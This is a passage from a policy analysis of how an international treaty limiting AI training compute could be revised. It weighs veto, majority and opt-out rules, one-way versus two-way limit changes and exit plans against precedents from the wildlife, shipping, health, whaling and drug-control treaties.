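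Suppose that each member of a council independently has a 50% chance of supporting a cut, a 30% chance of giving no answer and a 20% chance of opposing it. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the default matters:

| Council members | Cut survives if all must approve | Cut survives unless one vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |

The real difference would be smaller, because some governments that ignore a proposal would object if silence meant consent. Still, a cut that stands by default goes ahead even if a government is divided, distracted by an election or unwilling to be seen endorsing it. A government that wants to block the cut has to object openly and may have to explain why.

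Aarne and Petrie consider a harsher default, in which each update to the chips' rules would expire after a fixed time, such as three months. The chips would lock down if governments had not approved another update by then. Nobody could keep using an outdated rule just by refusing to negotiate. But any government with a veto could threaten to shut down the whole industry unless it got its way. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to renew the rules.

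Their remedy is to let a majority extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. With only three approvers, however, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. They also mention a fallback set of rules that would allow ordinary uses of AI but not the development of advanced models. A compute treaty could do something similar without special chips. If members failed to renew the limit, training runs above the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP would have to stop, but companies could keep using the models they already had. Governments that profit from training would then have a strong reason to agree, though they might also hesitate to join a treaty with such a clause.

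### Is the November draft consistent?

In the November draft, emergency changes need the council's approval after 30 days under Article III(4), while Article XIV makes routine changes subject only to a veto.

Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³ FLOP on 1 March, the United States approves and China never replies. An emergency cut would lapse at the end of the month, but Article XIV seems to leave a routine cut in force. The Director-General could therefore avoid the 30-day deadline by not calling the cut an emergency.

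Treating emergency and routine changes differently can reasonably be defended. An emergency change takes effect before any government has studied it, so active approval afterwards is a useful check. For a routine change, the technical body could notify governments and let them object before it takes effect, but the draft does not require such notice.

The drafters' commentary supports both readings. Scher and colleagues write that the technical body's decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", which suggests that a change stands until a member objects. In their notes on Article XIV, they argue that the agreement can resist pressure to relax thresholds because relaxing them requires consensus in the council, which suggests that a change needs approval.

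The draft is inconsistent as written, but the drafters could fix this by giving both procedures the same default. A routine change might take effect 30 days after the technical body announces it, unless a council member objects in writing. An emergency change might take effect immediately and remain in force after 30 days unless a council member objects in writing. The United States and China would each keep their veto, but neither could end a cut by failing to respond.

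### A double majority for compute

A double majority would require support from the states that host most AI chips and, separately, from the rest. The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule for developing countries and other parties. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* notes that some other organisations divide voters into chambers.

The drafters would first have to define the host group. If they defined it as the smallest group of states with a majority of the chips, it would have one member, because the United States alone has most of them by Epoch AI's figures. A minimum share would work better, such as 1% of the computing capacity that members have declared. Both MIRI drafts would supply the figures, since they require members to update a register of their large clusters every 90 days. Counting only declared chips would also give governments a small reason to declare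 them.

Location is a better test than ownership for deciding who votes, because a host government can send inspectors into a data center and cut off its power, whoever owns or rents the chips. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, since customers can rent many of these machines remotely.

The next choice is how to divide votes within the host group. Suppose it consists of the United States, China and six smaller hosts. The smaller hosts could outvote both large ones if each host had one vote, while the United States would decide alone if votes were based on capacity. One compromise would give the United States and China three votes each and the other six hosts one each. A cut would then need seven of the 12 votes. The United States and China could block a cut together, with their six votes, but neither could do so alone.

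To test the rule, suppose that the treaty has 100 members, eight of them hosts, and that efficiency has roughly tripled. The technical body proposes lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Consider three possible votes:

- **The United States objects.** China, four smaller hosts and 60 of the other 92 states vote in favour. The total is 65 to 35.
- **The United States and China both object.** All six smaller hosts and 80 other states vote in favour. The total is 86 to 14.
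- **Most non-hosts object.** All eight hosts vote in favour, but only 40 other states do. The total is 48 to 52.

| Rule | The United States objects | The United States and China object | Most non-hosts object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Council of the United States and China | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds majority | Fails | Passes | Fails |
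| Majority of votes weighted by capacity | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Double majority, one vote per host | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Double majority, three votes each for the United States and China | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Only the double majority with extra votes for the two largest hosts lets a cut pass over the objection of one of them but not both. When the United States objects, China's three votes and four from smaller hosts make exactly the seven needed, so the cut would fail if one more smaller host sided with the United States. China might consider the rule biased, since the United States could probably find three allies among the smaller hosts to block a cut more easily than China could.

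The non-host states could also demand something in return for their votes, such as access to approved models. Aarne and Petrie propose something close to this second chamber, in which smaller states act together as one approver, because these states may otherwise see little reason to join.

A hundred governments cannot decide in 24 hours. If the treaty gave them 30 days to vote, efficiency would rise about 9% in that time if it triples each year, and about 16% if it grows sixfold. That delay is tolerable, especially if the Director-General can impose the cut temporarily while they vote.

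### Would the United States and China join without a veto?

The main argument for a veto is that these two governments would refuse to join without one. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (September 2026) reported that the United States did not think global controls on AI were necessary, while China was open to international oversight within the United Nations. A government that doubts the need for any controls is unlikely to let others tighten them without its consent. Without the United States, a treaty would not cover nearly three-quarters of the world's recent AI computing capacity.

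The two governments would also have good reason to fear abuse. Aarne and Petrie warn that a coalition with enough votes could target a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, or force the leading developer to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on the power to block revisions. They add that states might accept a supermajority if they didn't know which of them it would one day outvote, since it could restrain whichever state became too powerful. But the United States and China can probably guess that the outvoted state would be one of them.

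A veto protects a government from unwelcome cuts but lets the limit weaken over time. Two years of deadlock would let the strongest permitted run gain ninefold in effective compute if growth is threefold a year, or 36-fold if it is sixfold. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. A veto keeps both sides under the same limit, but as the limit weakens, it stops constraining either of them.

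Under the November draft, a government whose proposed cut is vetoed can still tell its inspectors to refuse individual training runs, including those in the other country. The decay is therefore less certain than it would be under the voting rule alone. However, the other government could retaliate by refusing runs too, and refusals would not reduce the size of the clusters that owners may keep undeclared.

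A right to leave might partly replace a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted voting than where they decided unanimously. They interpret exit as insurance for weak states against later changes in policy. But under MIRI's drafts, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States would lose most of its AI industry by leaving, so it would hardly regard that right as a substitute for a veto. Easier exit terms would reassure it, but would also let a state leave to train a banned model.

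A more promising compromise would keep the veto but lower the limit on a fixed schedule unless both the United States and China agree to skip a cut. Deadlock would no longer keep the limit where it is, though either government could still veto a cut deeper than the scheduled one. Neither could stop a scheduled cut alone, but each would know the size of every scheduled cut before ratifying the treaty.

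## Can a state refuse a revision that the others adopt?

Besides choosing a voting rule, drafters must decide whether a revision binds a state that voted against it. An ordinary amendment binds only the states that ratify it, while an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every party. Many treaties use something in between, called tacit acceptance. A revision takes effect for every state that stays silent, and a state that objects by a deadline is usually exempt. This right to an exemption is an opt-out. (An objection under the Chemical Weapons Convention works differently, because it sends the proposal to a vote and exempts nobody.)

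The table compares three treaties that allow opt-outs. The last column shows how much algorithmic efficiency would rise before a revision took effect, at MIRI's rate of threefold a year.

| Subject | Time to refuse | Time until the revision takes effect | Effect of a refusal | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife trade | 90 days | 90 days | Exempts the state | 1.3-fold |
| Shipping | At least 10 months | At least 16 months | Exempts the state; enough refusals stop the revision for everybody | 4.3-fold |
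| Health | 10 months | 12 months | Exempts the state | 3-fold |

### Wildlife trade

A party to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) can opt out of a change to the treaty's lists of protected species. Appendix I bans most commercial trade in the species it lists, while Appendix II requires permits. The parties meet about every three years and can change these lists by a two-thirds vote. A change takes effect 90 days after the meeting unless the parties agree on a later date, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026). During those 90 days, any party may enter a reservation, and the others then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species.

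Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the parties to CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, held 46 rounds of voting and added 77 species at their meeting in Samarkand in late 2025. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which has no opt-out, have never voted. The right to refuse a listing may make governments more willing to vote, although most wildlife listings also cost them less than a ban on an industrial chemical.

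Iceland and Japan both have reservations on fin whales, so Icelandic companies have been able to sell whale meat to Japan despite the Appendix I listing. Iceland's reservation would be much less useful without Japan's, because an exporter needs a buyer in a country that is also free to import. A state that opted out of a lower compute limit could train a model above that limit without a partner, once it had the chips.

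### Health rules

The International Health Regulations set out how countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks of disease. World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, including a new highest level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The WHO's Director-General notified governments on 19 September 2024, and they had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research organisation, contrasts this opt-out procedure with the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which binds a state only once that state ratifies it.

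The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, one day before the deadline. The State Department and the US health department (HHS) objected in a joint statement that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority and threatened national sovereignty. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the WHO could use them to order lockdowns. Legal experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this false, because the WHO can only issue non-binding recommendations.

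The United States had proposed 13 amendments in January 2022 and was a key party to the negotiations, but it had a new administration by the deadline. A long objection period gives governments time to study a revision, but an election during that period can also change a government's position.

Ten other states rejected the amendments. Seven of the eleven, including Germany and Canada, did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and they plan to withdraw their rejections once that happens. An earlier amendment shortened the time allowed for refusals from 18 months to ten, which may have made such rejections more common. A compute treaty would need a far shorter deadline, so more governments might refuse a cut just to gain time.

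The health rules also treat partial refusals more strictly than complete ones. If a state rejects only part of an amendment, the other states have three months to object to this reservation. If a third of them object and the state does not withdraw it, the World Health Assembly can disallow the reservation as incompatible with the purpose of the rules. A state that rejects the whole amendment faces no such review. A compute treaty could review every opt-out this way, but an exemption that let one state train larger models than the rest would rarely pass the review.

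### Shipping rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, uses tacit acceptance to update its main convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL. IMO describes the steps for air pollution rules, which are in the convention's Annex VI:

1. Two-thirds of the parties to the annex present and voting must adopt the change. Abstentions do not count.
2. The parties then have at least ten months to object.
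3. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

The annex has 108 parties. If all of them vote, 72 can adopt a change against 36, but those 36 are exactly a third of the parties, so they can still stop the change by objecting afterwards. If only 60 parties vote and 40 are in favour, the 20 opponents need 16 more parties to object, unless the 20 have half the world's tonnage between them.

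The tonnage test counts ships by the country that registers them, so Liberia, which has one of the largest registries, has far more weight than the United States. A similar test based on computing capacity would instead give the United States more weight. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States could block any cut on its own, while China could only exempt itself from one.

### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

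The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would require large ships to use progressively cleaner fuel and charge those that exceed the emission limits. A committee of member states approved the draft in April 2025 and planned to adopt it in October. Under tacit acceptance, it could have taken effect in 2027.

The United States called the framework a carbon tax imposed by an unaccountable UN body. It threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions, port fees, visa restrictions and limits on access to American ports, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. At the October meeting, it joined Saudi Arabia in proposing that the framework take effect only by explicit acceptance, the trade publication Riviera reports. Under that procedure, governments would have had to accept the framework individually, and it would have had no certain starting date.

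*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains why this choice was so important. The drafters had written fixed dates into the text, beginning just after the 16 months that tacit acceptance takes. Under explicit acceptance, the rules might have taken effect, if they ever did, after some duties were due to start. BIMCO adds that states have for 50 years used tacit acceptance to amend the IMO's pollution and safety conventions.

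The delegates never voted on which procedure to use. After Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, they postponed the matter for a year by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. The Maritime Executive points out that even if supporters had won the vote on adoption, states with more than half of world tonnage could still have blocked the deal by objecting.

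A weakness of the IMO's voting rules is that countries can help postpone an amendment they have no right to vote on. Any IMO member may vote on a postponement, which needs only a simple majority, but only the 108 parties to the annex may vote on adopting an amendment to it. Since 127 countries voted or abstained on the postponement, at least 19 of them had no right to vote on the framework. A compute treaty could avoid this by limiting the vote on a delay to the states that may vote on the revision, and by requiring the same majority for both.

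Supporters of the Net-Zero Framework fared no better in 2026. The IMO adopted a large emission control area in the Atlantic that spring (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC*), so the procedure still worked for less controversial rules. The framework survived a round of talks in September largely unchanged (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). By late November, however, several delegations were arguing that the convention's annex did not permit mandatory payments (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*).

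The October 2025 session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but the IMO did not reconvene it. Delegates instead approved a three-page outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the new text would at first set a single tier of emission targets instead of two, and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a common fund. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest.

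The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Talks will continue in April 2027. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the adjourned session could resume that October, and cites a Financial Times report of new American sanctions threats.

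States never adopted the framework, so the ten-month period for objections never began, and nobody knows whether the rule would have survived it. According to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the United States and its allies prevented adoption by pressuring other governments and delaying the vote, even though most countries supported the framework's core design. Tacit acceptance saves time after a vote, but it doesn't protect governments from a major power's threats before the vote.

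The United States could have let the others adopt the framework and then opted out. Opting out would probably have gained it little, because its ships would still have had to satisfy inspectors in foreign ports. A government that disliked a lower compute limit would find opting out much more attractive, because its companies could keep training at home.

### What one opt-out does to a compute limit

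Wildlife and shipping rules still do some good when a few states refuse them. If countries with a tenth of the world's ships opted out of a fuel standard, the other nine-tenths would still pollute less. A country that closes its market to a rare species reduces demand even if its neighbour's market stays open.

Suppose that 100 states each have a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and all but one lower it to 10²³. The average limit falls by 89%, but the largest lawful training run is still 10²⁴ FLOP. If the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a model above a certain capability, the cut has failed.

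Partial compliance would help more if each run carried a small, separate risk of an accident. Suppose this risk is 1% per run and developers carry out 50 large runs a year. The chance of at least one accident that year is then 39%. If most states banned such runs and only five took place, the chance would fall to 5%.

That calculation assumes that developers don't move to the state that opted out, but moving would be fairly easy. At the price Scher and colleagues give, a thousand H100 chips cost about $31 million, and they can complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Foreign companies could also rent chips there remotely. Even a state with no AI industry could therefore undermine the limit by importing chips and letting foreign developers use them.

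The time other states would have to respond depends on which state refuses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A refusal by the United States or China would therefore be the most urgent problem. It would probably also end the cut for both countries, since neither would willingly accept a limit ten times lower than the other's.

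The timing of objections could make this worse. If China objected a day before the deadline, as the United States did with the health amendments, the American government would have almost no time to respond. Both governments might therefore object early as a precaution. Drafters could give the remaining states another two weeks to respond after any objection, or cancel the cut for everyone if a major host of AI chips refused it. Cancelling the cut would keep the two countries under the same limit, but would give each major host a veto.

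### Delay, lost access to chips, or withdrawal

A delayed start gives reluctant governments more time without permanently exempting them. CITES parties can agree to delay a listing, but offering a delay doesn't always secure enough votes. In 2025 the European Union, Honduras and Panama proposed listing all freshwater eels of the genus Anguilla, with an 18-month delay. The parties still rejected the proposal by 100 votes to 35, with eight abstentions, according to Robin des Bois' *Eight pieces of good news and two pieces of bad news* (2025).

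In 18 months, algorithmic efficiency would rise about fivefold at the threefold yearly rate and 15-fold at the sixfold rate. Delaying an entire cut that long would defeat its purpose. A narrower delay could let developers finish runs that inspectors had already approved, while banning new runs above the lower limit from the first day. A government that needed its parliament's approval could have a few extra months if it also banned those new runs from the first day.

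A treaty could also let a state refuse a revision but have the other members stop supplying it with computing power. They would stop selling it AI chips and chipmaking machines, and would stop renting computing capacity to its companies. This goes further than CITES, where a state with a reservation loses its trading rights only for the species concerned.

The threat would deter a state that had few chips and could not make its own. It would be much less of a deterrent to a state that already owned 10,000 H100s, which could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Members could demand that the state first hand over or disable its large clusters, as MIRI's drafts require of a departing state. But the state could not then use its exemption, so it would lose as much by opting out as by leaving.

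The last option is to let a state escape a revision only by withdrawing from the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol does. The state would then have to give up all the treaty's benefits to avoid one cut, which should deter it from refusing over small disagreements. But it might withdraw anyway, and it could then train with 10²⁶ FLOP or more with no inspectors present. If it had instead been allowed to opt out of a cut to 10²³ FLOP, it would still be bound by the old limit of 10²⁴, and inspectors could still visit.

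This is the best argument for opt-outs, but it is weaker than it looks. Opting out has so few consequences for a government that many might do it, whereas only a government with a grave objection would leave the treaty. For the compute limit itself, it therefore seems better to make withdrawal the only exit and allow short extensions for approved runs. Opt-outs would do less harm for equipment lists, because the remaining suppliers' controls would still have some effect. A state that makes none of the listed items could refuse an entry without doing much damage, provided it did not resell those items.

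Drafters would also have to settle whether revisions bind a state that has given notice of withdrawal but not yet left. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO when it rejected the health amendments. HHS noted that without the rejection, the amendments would have become binding despite the withdrawal, because leaving the organisation does not release a state from the regulations. If cuts adopted during the 12-month notice period in MIRI's drafts did not bind a departing state, any government could escape a new limit at once by announcing its departure, and later cancel the announcement.

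## Should the body only be able to tighten the limits, or also to relax them?

If governments cannot opt out of a revision, they will want to know whether the treaty body can undo a mistaken one. Drafters have three main designs to choose from:

| Design | To lower the limit | To raise the limit | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening only | Vote of the body | Amendment | *A Narrow Path*, which plans for lower thresholds |
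| Equal power both ways | Vote of the body | The same vote | MIRI's September draft |
| Easy tightening, hard relaxation | Ordinary vote | Larger majority or stronger evidence | *Keep the Future Human*; in practice, MIRI's November draft |

Under the September draft, eight of fifteen council members can raise or lower the limit. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that amendments are hard to pass so that the treaty can withstand short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. But the council can change a threshold without an amendment, so this protection does not cover the compute limit.

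The November draft gives the United States and China the same veto over tightening the limits as over relaxing them, but either government can tighten them in practice by refusing large training runs.

The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human propose that an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, but could raise it only if this is safe, for example if developers can offer provable guarantees. Nobody can yet prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, so this test would rule out increases for now.

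### The case for one-way power

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year, so most revisions will have to lower it. Wrongly relaxing the limit is also harder to reverse than wrongly tightening it, because a government can later license a training run that it wrongly banned, but it cannot recall a dangerous model. Pressure to relax the limit will be strong, because companies and governments that want better models have more to gain from a higher limit than most members have from a lower one.

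However, banning increases would not stop the limit from loosening. If efficiency triples each year, two years without a cut have the same effect as a ninefold increase in the limit. If the treaty required a two-thirds majority for a cut and three-quarters for an increase, just over a third of the members could effectively relax the limit by voting against every cut. To make relaxation hard, the treaty would have to schedule regular cuts and require a three-quarters majority to skip one.

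The Director-General's 30-day emergency power in MIRI's drafts should probably only allow cuts to the compute limits, but neither draft restricts it this way. A government might argue for an increase because it urgently needed a larger model to defend itself against a country outside the treaty. In 30 days at full speed, 10,000 H100 chips can complete a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 times the original limit. The council could restore the old limit afterwards, but the new model would still exist.

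### The case for being able to relax

The first limit and the rate at which it needs to fall will both be guesses, so the body will sometimes cut the limit too far. Even Scher and colleagues, who favour a long halt, warn that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions if nobody checked them.

Safety research may also enable developers to control much more capable models, which would make a previously sensible limit needlessly strict. If the body could only tighten limits, relaxing this one would require a treaty amendment, and under MIRI's September draft any single party could block it.

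A body that can only tighten the limits might also be too cautious about doing so, and make fewer cuts than one that can relax them too. A government that is 70% sure a cut is needed might support it if the body could reverse it the next year, but oppose it if reversing it would take a new treaty.

### A cut based on the wrong rate

Suppose a treaty starts with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and aims to keep the effective compute of the largest permitted run constant. Its body believes that efficiency is growing sixfold a year, so it divides the limit by six after the first year and again after the second, bringing it to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. New tests then show that efficiency was growing only threefold a year. The limit should have been 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, four times as high.

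| Design | Limit at year 2, after any correction | Effective compute | Limit at year 3 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening only | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| Equal power both ways | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Hard relaxation, vote succeeds | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Hard relaxation, vote fails | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.5 × 10²³ |

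A body with equal power to tighten and relax the limit can reverse an excessive cut at once. A body that can only tighten has to stop cutting and wait for efficiency gains to make up for the mistake. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a limit set four times too low holds companies back for ln 4 / ln 3 years, or about 15 months.

If the body makes the opposite mistake and assumes threefold growth when the true rate is sixfold, its limit after two years is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the strongest permitted run has four times the intended effective compute. All three designs let the body cut the limit immediately, but a cut does not remove models that developers have already trained. This is a good reason to make tightening easier than relaxing.

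The 15-month wait depends on efficiency continuing to grow. If it grew only 20% a year, the same error would take about seven and a half years to disappear, and if growth stopped, the limit would stay four times too low indefinitely. MIRI's drafts restrict research to stop that growth, so the better those restrictions worked, the more the body would need the power to raise the limit.

### The whaling moratorium

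The International Whaling Commission shows how hard it can be to lift a ban when doing so requires a large majority. Under the 1946 whaling convention, each member government has one vote, and changing catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero. The 25 votes in favor were one more than required.

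The whaling moratorium took effect from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. Its text, quoted by the California Coastal Commission (2010), required the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and "consider modification of this provision". According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, members had struggled to agree on catch limits partly because the scientific data were uncertain, and the moratorium's wording implied that better knowledge might allow whaling to resume for some stocks.

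The commission's scientists then reviewed the stocks and developed a new method for calculating safe catches. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to set commercial limits, because members could not agree on inspections and many opposed whaling altogether. The promised review therefore did not end the zero limits. If the limits had been set to expire in 1990 unless members renewed them by three-quarters of the votes, opponents of whaling, rather than its supporters, would have needed the large majority.

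The whaling convention lets governments opt out of a change by objecting within 90 days, according to a 1989 notice reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission. If any government objects, the others get more time to decide whether to object too. *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, which took effect for everyone else on 3 February 1983.

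Peru withdrew its objection that July. Japan gave up its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and later resumed commercial whaling under limits it set for itself. Japan had to ask the commission for permission, and in 1998 the commission refused its request to catch 50 minke whales for coastal communities, as it had in previous years (International Whaling Commission, 1999).

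Japan tried again in 2018 and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, while ending its hunts in the Antarctic. Unlike Japan, Norway had kept its objection and could go on whaling as a member, which gives other governments a reason to keep theirs. If a compute treaty allowed no opt-outs, a government worried that it could never get a limit relaxed might refuse to join.

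The need for a large majority has also protected the ban. In 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32 for a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. Under a simple-majority rule, the same governments might have lifted it that day. The ban has also survived a more recent challenge. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda and several other island states proposed a resolution that would have reopened the question, but it was dropped on the last day of the meeting.

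The three-quarters rule also makes it hard to tighten protection. At the same meeting, supporters of a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, who have been trying since the 1990s, again fell short of the required majority, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). A compute treaty that copied this rule would make the limit hard to change in either direction, while better algorithms would, in effect, steadily loosen it.

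### The cannabis vote

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, can relax drug controls by a simple majority. It updates the four schedules of drugs in the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. Cannabis had been in both Schedule I, which limits a drug to medical and scientific use, and Schedule IV, for drugs the treaty treats as especially dangerous and of little medical value.

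A change to the schedules begins with a recommendation from the WHO. The commission can accept or reject the recommendation but cannot substitute its own. If it accepts, the change takes effect for each party when that party receives notice. Within 90 days, any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV. The commission postponed the vote twice, then approved the change on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. If one supporter had voted against it, the proposal would have failed on a tie. A two-thirds rule would have required 35 of the 52 votes cast.

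The decision changed little in practice, because cannabis stayed in Schedule I and governments could keep stricter national laws. The commission did not adopt the WHO's other proposals on cannabis. Although relaxation required only a simple majority, cannabis had been in Schedule IV for 59 years, largely because WHO experts did not fully review it until 2018.

A majority of two votes is a weak basis for raising a compute limit, because somebody may train a dangerous model before members regret the decision and reverse it. Relaxing a drug control does limited harm in the time it takes members to restore it. But a compute treaty could usefully copy the requirement for a scientific recommendation. The technical body would have to publish evidence that a higher limit was safe before members could vote on it, so a group of governments could not raise the limit on votes alone.

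### Unequal majorities and expiry dates

A treaty could let a council of fifteen lower the limit with eight votes but require twelve to raise it. This would make a hasty increase unlikely, but a temporary majority could impose a cut that is hard to reverse. Eight governments might make a severe cut after an alarming incident. Two years later, eleven might want to reverse it, and the remaining four could stop them.

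Expiry dates would reduce this problem. Cuts that followed the expected growth in efficiency could be permanent, while a deeper cut would lapse after 18 months unless eight members, a majority, renewed it. If it lapsed, the limit would return to its scheduled level, not to the original 10²⁴ FLOP. Raising the limit above the schedule would still take twelve votes.

A maximum annual step would bound errors in both directions. Suppose the body could cut the limit by at most a factor of ten each year. If it made the maximum cut two years in a row while efficiency tripled each year, the limit would end up about 11 times too low. If the body then stopped cutting, continued efficiency growth would erase the error in about 2.2 years. The treaty would need an exception for a breakthrough that improved efficiency more than tenfold, and the emergency power could provide it.

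The maximum step for increases should apply to effective compute. A rule that let the body double the limit each year would allow effective compute to rise sixfold in a year when efficiency tripled.

### Carve-outs for safe uses

The body could reduce the harm from an overly strict limit by granting carve-outs, the exemptions that both MIRI drafts allow. A hospital group that needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on medical scans could apply for a carve-out.

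But a developer could describe a general-purpose model as medical. The whaling convention has a similar exemption, which lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research. Japan caught thousands of whales this way during the moratorium. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research. MIRI's drafts avoid part of this problem because the treaty's own bodies grant the exemptions.

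The body would also need a test for what counts as safe. Aguirre proposes lighter liability rules for AI that is narrow (built for a fixed set of tasks), weak (below expert level at those tasks) or passive (barely able to act without human involvement). The same categories could guide exemptions, but the body should probably require an AI system to fit more than one, because a narrow model that designs viruses could be very dangerous.

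### Does MIRI's agreement have an exit plan?

A treaty that halts AI development also needs a way to end the halt. Critics of MIRI's agreement, including some who prefer a slow, controlled build-up of AI, say that it has no exit plan. They argue that governments may not sustain a halt for decades, and that similar arrangements often break down in war games. They also worry that the agreement slows safety research, because researchers learn more from studying capable models.

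Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules. Once researchers had a credible case that a more capable model was safe, the body could allow them to train it. Until then, safety researchers who needed more compute could ask for an exemption. Defenders think today's drafters know too little to write a detailed plan, and that the people in charge later will be better placed to decide.

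Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- safety researchers have solved problems in aligning AI with human intentions for years, and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a globally monitored project develops AI cautiously.

The explanatory text adds that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The articles do not include these conditions, so they do not oblige anyone to assess them or to act if they are met. The commentary on the September draft defends leaving out a plan for the future by arguing that governments can agree to stop a race to superintelligence without agreeing on what should follow. *If Anyone Builds It* treats agreement on what follows as an additional, difficult step that governments could negotiate separately.

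The defenders are right that the agreement contains a way to raise the limit, but raising it would not by itself end the halt. Article I of both drafts forbids developing superintelligence by any means, so building it lawfully would require an amendment even if the body had raised the compute limit to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under either draft, a single government's refusal could be enough to block the amendment.

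Even with a modest exit, capabilities might jump if the body raised the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in one day, because companies could combine larger runs with methods they had stored up. A schedule could spread the same increase over five years, at about 0.25% a day, and let the body pause or reverse it if tests showed unexpected dangers. But if efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would rise 24,300-fold in that time.

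To allow only a hundredfold rise in effective compute, the body would have to lower the limit slightly, to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the end. An exit schedule should therefore specify how fast effective compute may grow, and the body would adjust the limit in FLOP to match. Both governments could agree to such a schedule in the original treaty, to start only after a published finding that the safety conditions had been met.

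## Does a revision become law inside a country without its legislature's approval?

A revision usually does not become domestic law unless the legislature approves it or has approved such revisions in advance. A treaty binds states, so when a treaty body lowers a compute limit, each member owes the others a duty to enforce the new limit. But companies have to obey domestic law, which may still contain the old one.

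Suppose the body lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and a company in Texas then trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the American statute still sets the limit at 10²⁴, the United States has broken the treaty but the company has committed no offence. The other members could hold the American government responsible, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

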